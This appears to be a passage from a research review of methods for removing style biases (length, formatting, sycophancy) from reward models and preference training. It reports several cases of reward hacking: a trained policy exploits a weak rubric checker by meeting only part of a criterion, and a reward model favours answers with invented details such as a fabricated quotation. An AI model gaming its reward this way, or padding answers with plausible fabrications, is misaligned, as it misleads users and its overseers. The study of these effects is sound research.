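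In Huang and colleagues' own tests, DPO with calibrated rewards recovered part of the average loss that ordinary DPO caused across eight benchmarks. This also fits the idea of crowding out, although an average can hide a loss on a single benchmark.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published remedies for reward bias. Answers got worse in at least one setting with five of them, including the two in the retest. One of the five was the balanced data that Singhal and colleagues tried. Studies of another 12 reported better results after training or selection but didn't adequately track other style features. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure how the correction itself affected the final answers. No study of the 30 remedies reported enough evidence to certify success, and none measured the trained model's confidence.

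Lamparth and colleagues want developers to certify a method by using the corrected reward in training or best-of-n with at least two different starting models, then reporting correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. By this standard, a method that makes answers more correct but also slightly warmer doesn't fully succeed, although many users would be happy with it. The 25 other methods lack this evidence, but they haven't necessarily failed.

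### Learning how biased the raters are

Two methods from September 2026 can correct several kinds of style. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator a bias score, θ, for an attribute such as being long or containing Markdown:

P(annotator's choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m − θ × d))

As in Park and colleagues' formula, m is the difference in the rewards that the policy implies. The value of d is 1 if only the chosen answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. In their method, the developer sets the strength of the correction by hand, whereas BA-DPO learns θ from the votes while it trains the policy.

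The votes can show that one annotator favours long answers more than another does, but not whether all annotators overvalue length or longer answers really are better. This is because raising every θ by the same amount, and lowering the policy's own reward for length to match, leaves every predicted vote unchanged. BA-DPO therefore needs an outside decision about how common the attribute should be, and its default target is the reference model's rate. Ferrara and colleagues call this decision normative, and any attempt to remove style using votes alone requires it.

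BA-DPO was tested on models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. In one dataset, the answers carried signatures with gender- and race-coded names, and 60 simulated annotators were biased toward some of the names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of name from an even split to 96%, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. Correcting for only one of the two biases left the other in place and only partly reduced the targeted one.

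The second dataset, MultiPref, has about 31,000 judgements by 227 real annotators. On this dataset, BA-DPO removed only about half of the extra length that DPO had added. Ferrara and colleagues report no loss in judged quality and no increase in KL divergence, but they don't claim that quality improved. The result therefore shows that a developer can remove some of the style without lowering judged quality, but not that removing it helps training improve substance.

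### Editing the reward model directly

BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, changes only the last layer of a finished reward model. That layer calculates the score as w · h plus a constant, where h is the model's internal representation of an answer and w is a list of weights. If C is the direction in which h changes as answers get longer, the edit is:

new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

At λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. The method learns such edits for length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis. For each new dataset, it selects at most four of them, without needing labels for which answers people preferred.

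Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. On the Arena votes in which style favoured the rejected answer, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, still only about chance. Simply penalising elaborate answers would raise both scores, but Liu and colleagues limited this risk by choosing edits that only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary preference data.

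They also trained two policies with GRPO, one using a 7-billion-parameter reward model and the other using an edited version of it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policies' answers from 1 to 10 and scored them for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, where lower scores are better.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
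| | Unedited | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Unedited | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

For Qwen, the unedited reward made answers longer but hardly better, while the edited reward improved quality nearly six times as much. Crowding out predicts this pattern. But that larger gain was only 0.29 points on a ten-point scale, and for Llama the edit made no difference to quality. The ratings also came from one AI model and don't measure whether the answers were correct.

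### Changing what the judge is asked

All of these corrections start from a single overall judgement and try to remove style afterwards. Developers can instead ask for separate judgements of accuracy, completeness and presentation. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues (2023), whose work Lamparth and colleagues discuss, trained a model with three reward models:

reward = a × relevance + b × factuality + c × completeness

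Giving relevance more weight made answers shorter and lowered their scores for factuality and completeness. These scores came from the reward models used in training, not from checking the facts. Separate scores let developers see such trade-offs and choose between them, but don't remove them. A separate accuracy score helps only if the judge can find the errors, and Minghao Wu and Aji's crowd workers missed serious ones even when they scored accuracy separately.

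Rubrics break the judgement down further. A developer writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and a language model awards an answer points for the criteria it meets. This can bring back the preference for length, because most criteria reward an answer for including something. Suppose nine of ten criteria each give a point for covering a topic, and the tenth takes a point away for a false claim. Adding a paragraph that covers two more topics but makes a false claim still raises the score by one point.

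Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in a real training run, according to Lamparth and colleagues. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer answers tended to meet more of them. Judges who didn't use the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, on a 1-to-7 scale. But they rated it lower for factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. This was a single run, so we can't conclude that rubrics generally have this effect.

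The model that checks the criteria can also make mistakes that training exploits. When the checker was weak, a panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the newly awarded points early in training and 65% by the end. The policy had learned, for example, to meet only part of a criterion that asked for several things.

Giving raters tools addresses the errors themselves, but its benefit is hard to isolate. The Skywork-V2 reward models, which were trained partly on judgments from annotators with such tools, are less influenced by style than most, but the tools were only one of several changes. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study also had tools and still missed many wrong answers.

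Checking facts for part of the data also did not stop the reward model from scoring convincing detail highly. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the Skywork-V2 model they used in their length experiment. The audit compared pairs of answers of similar length and found that the model gave higher scores to answers with invented supporting details, including a fabricated quotation from a named official.
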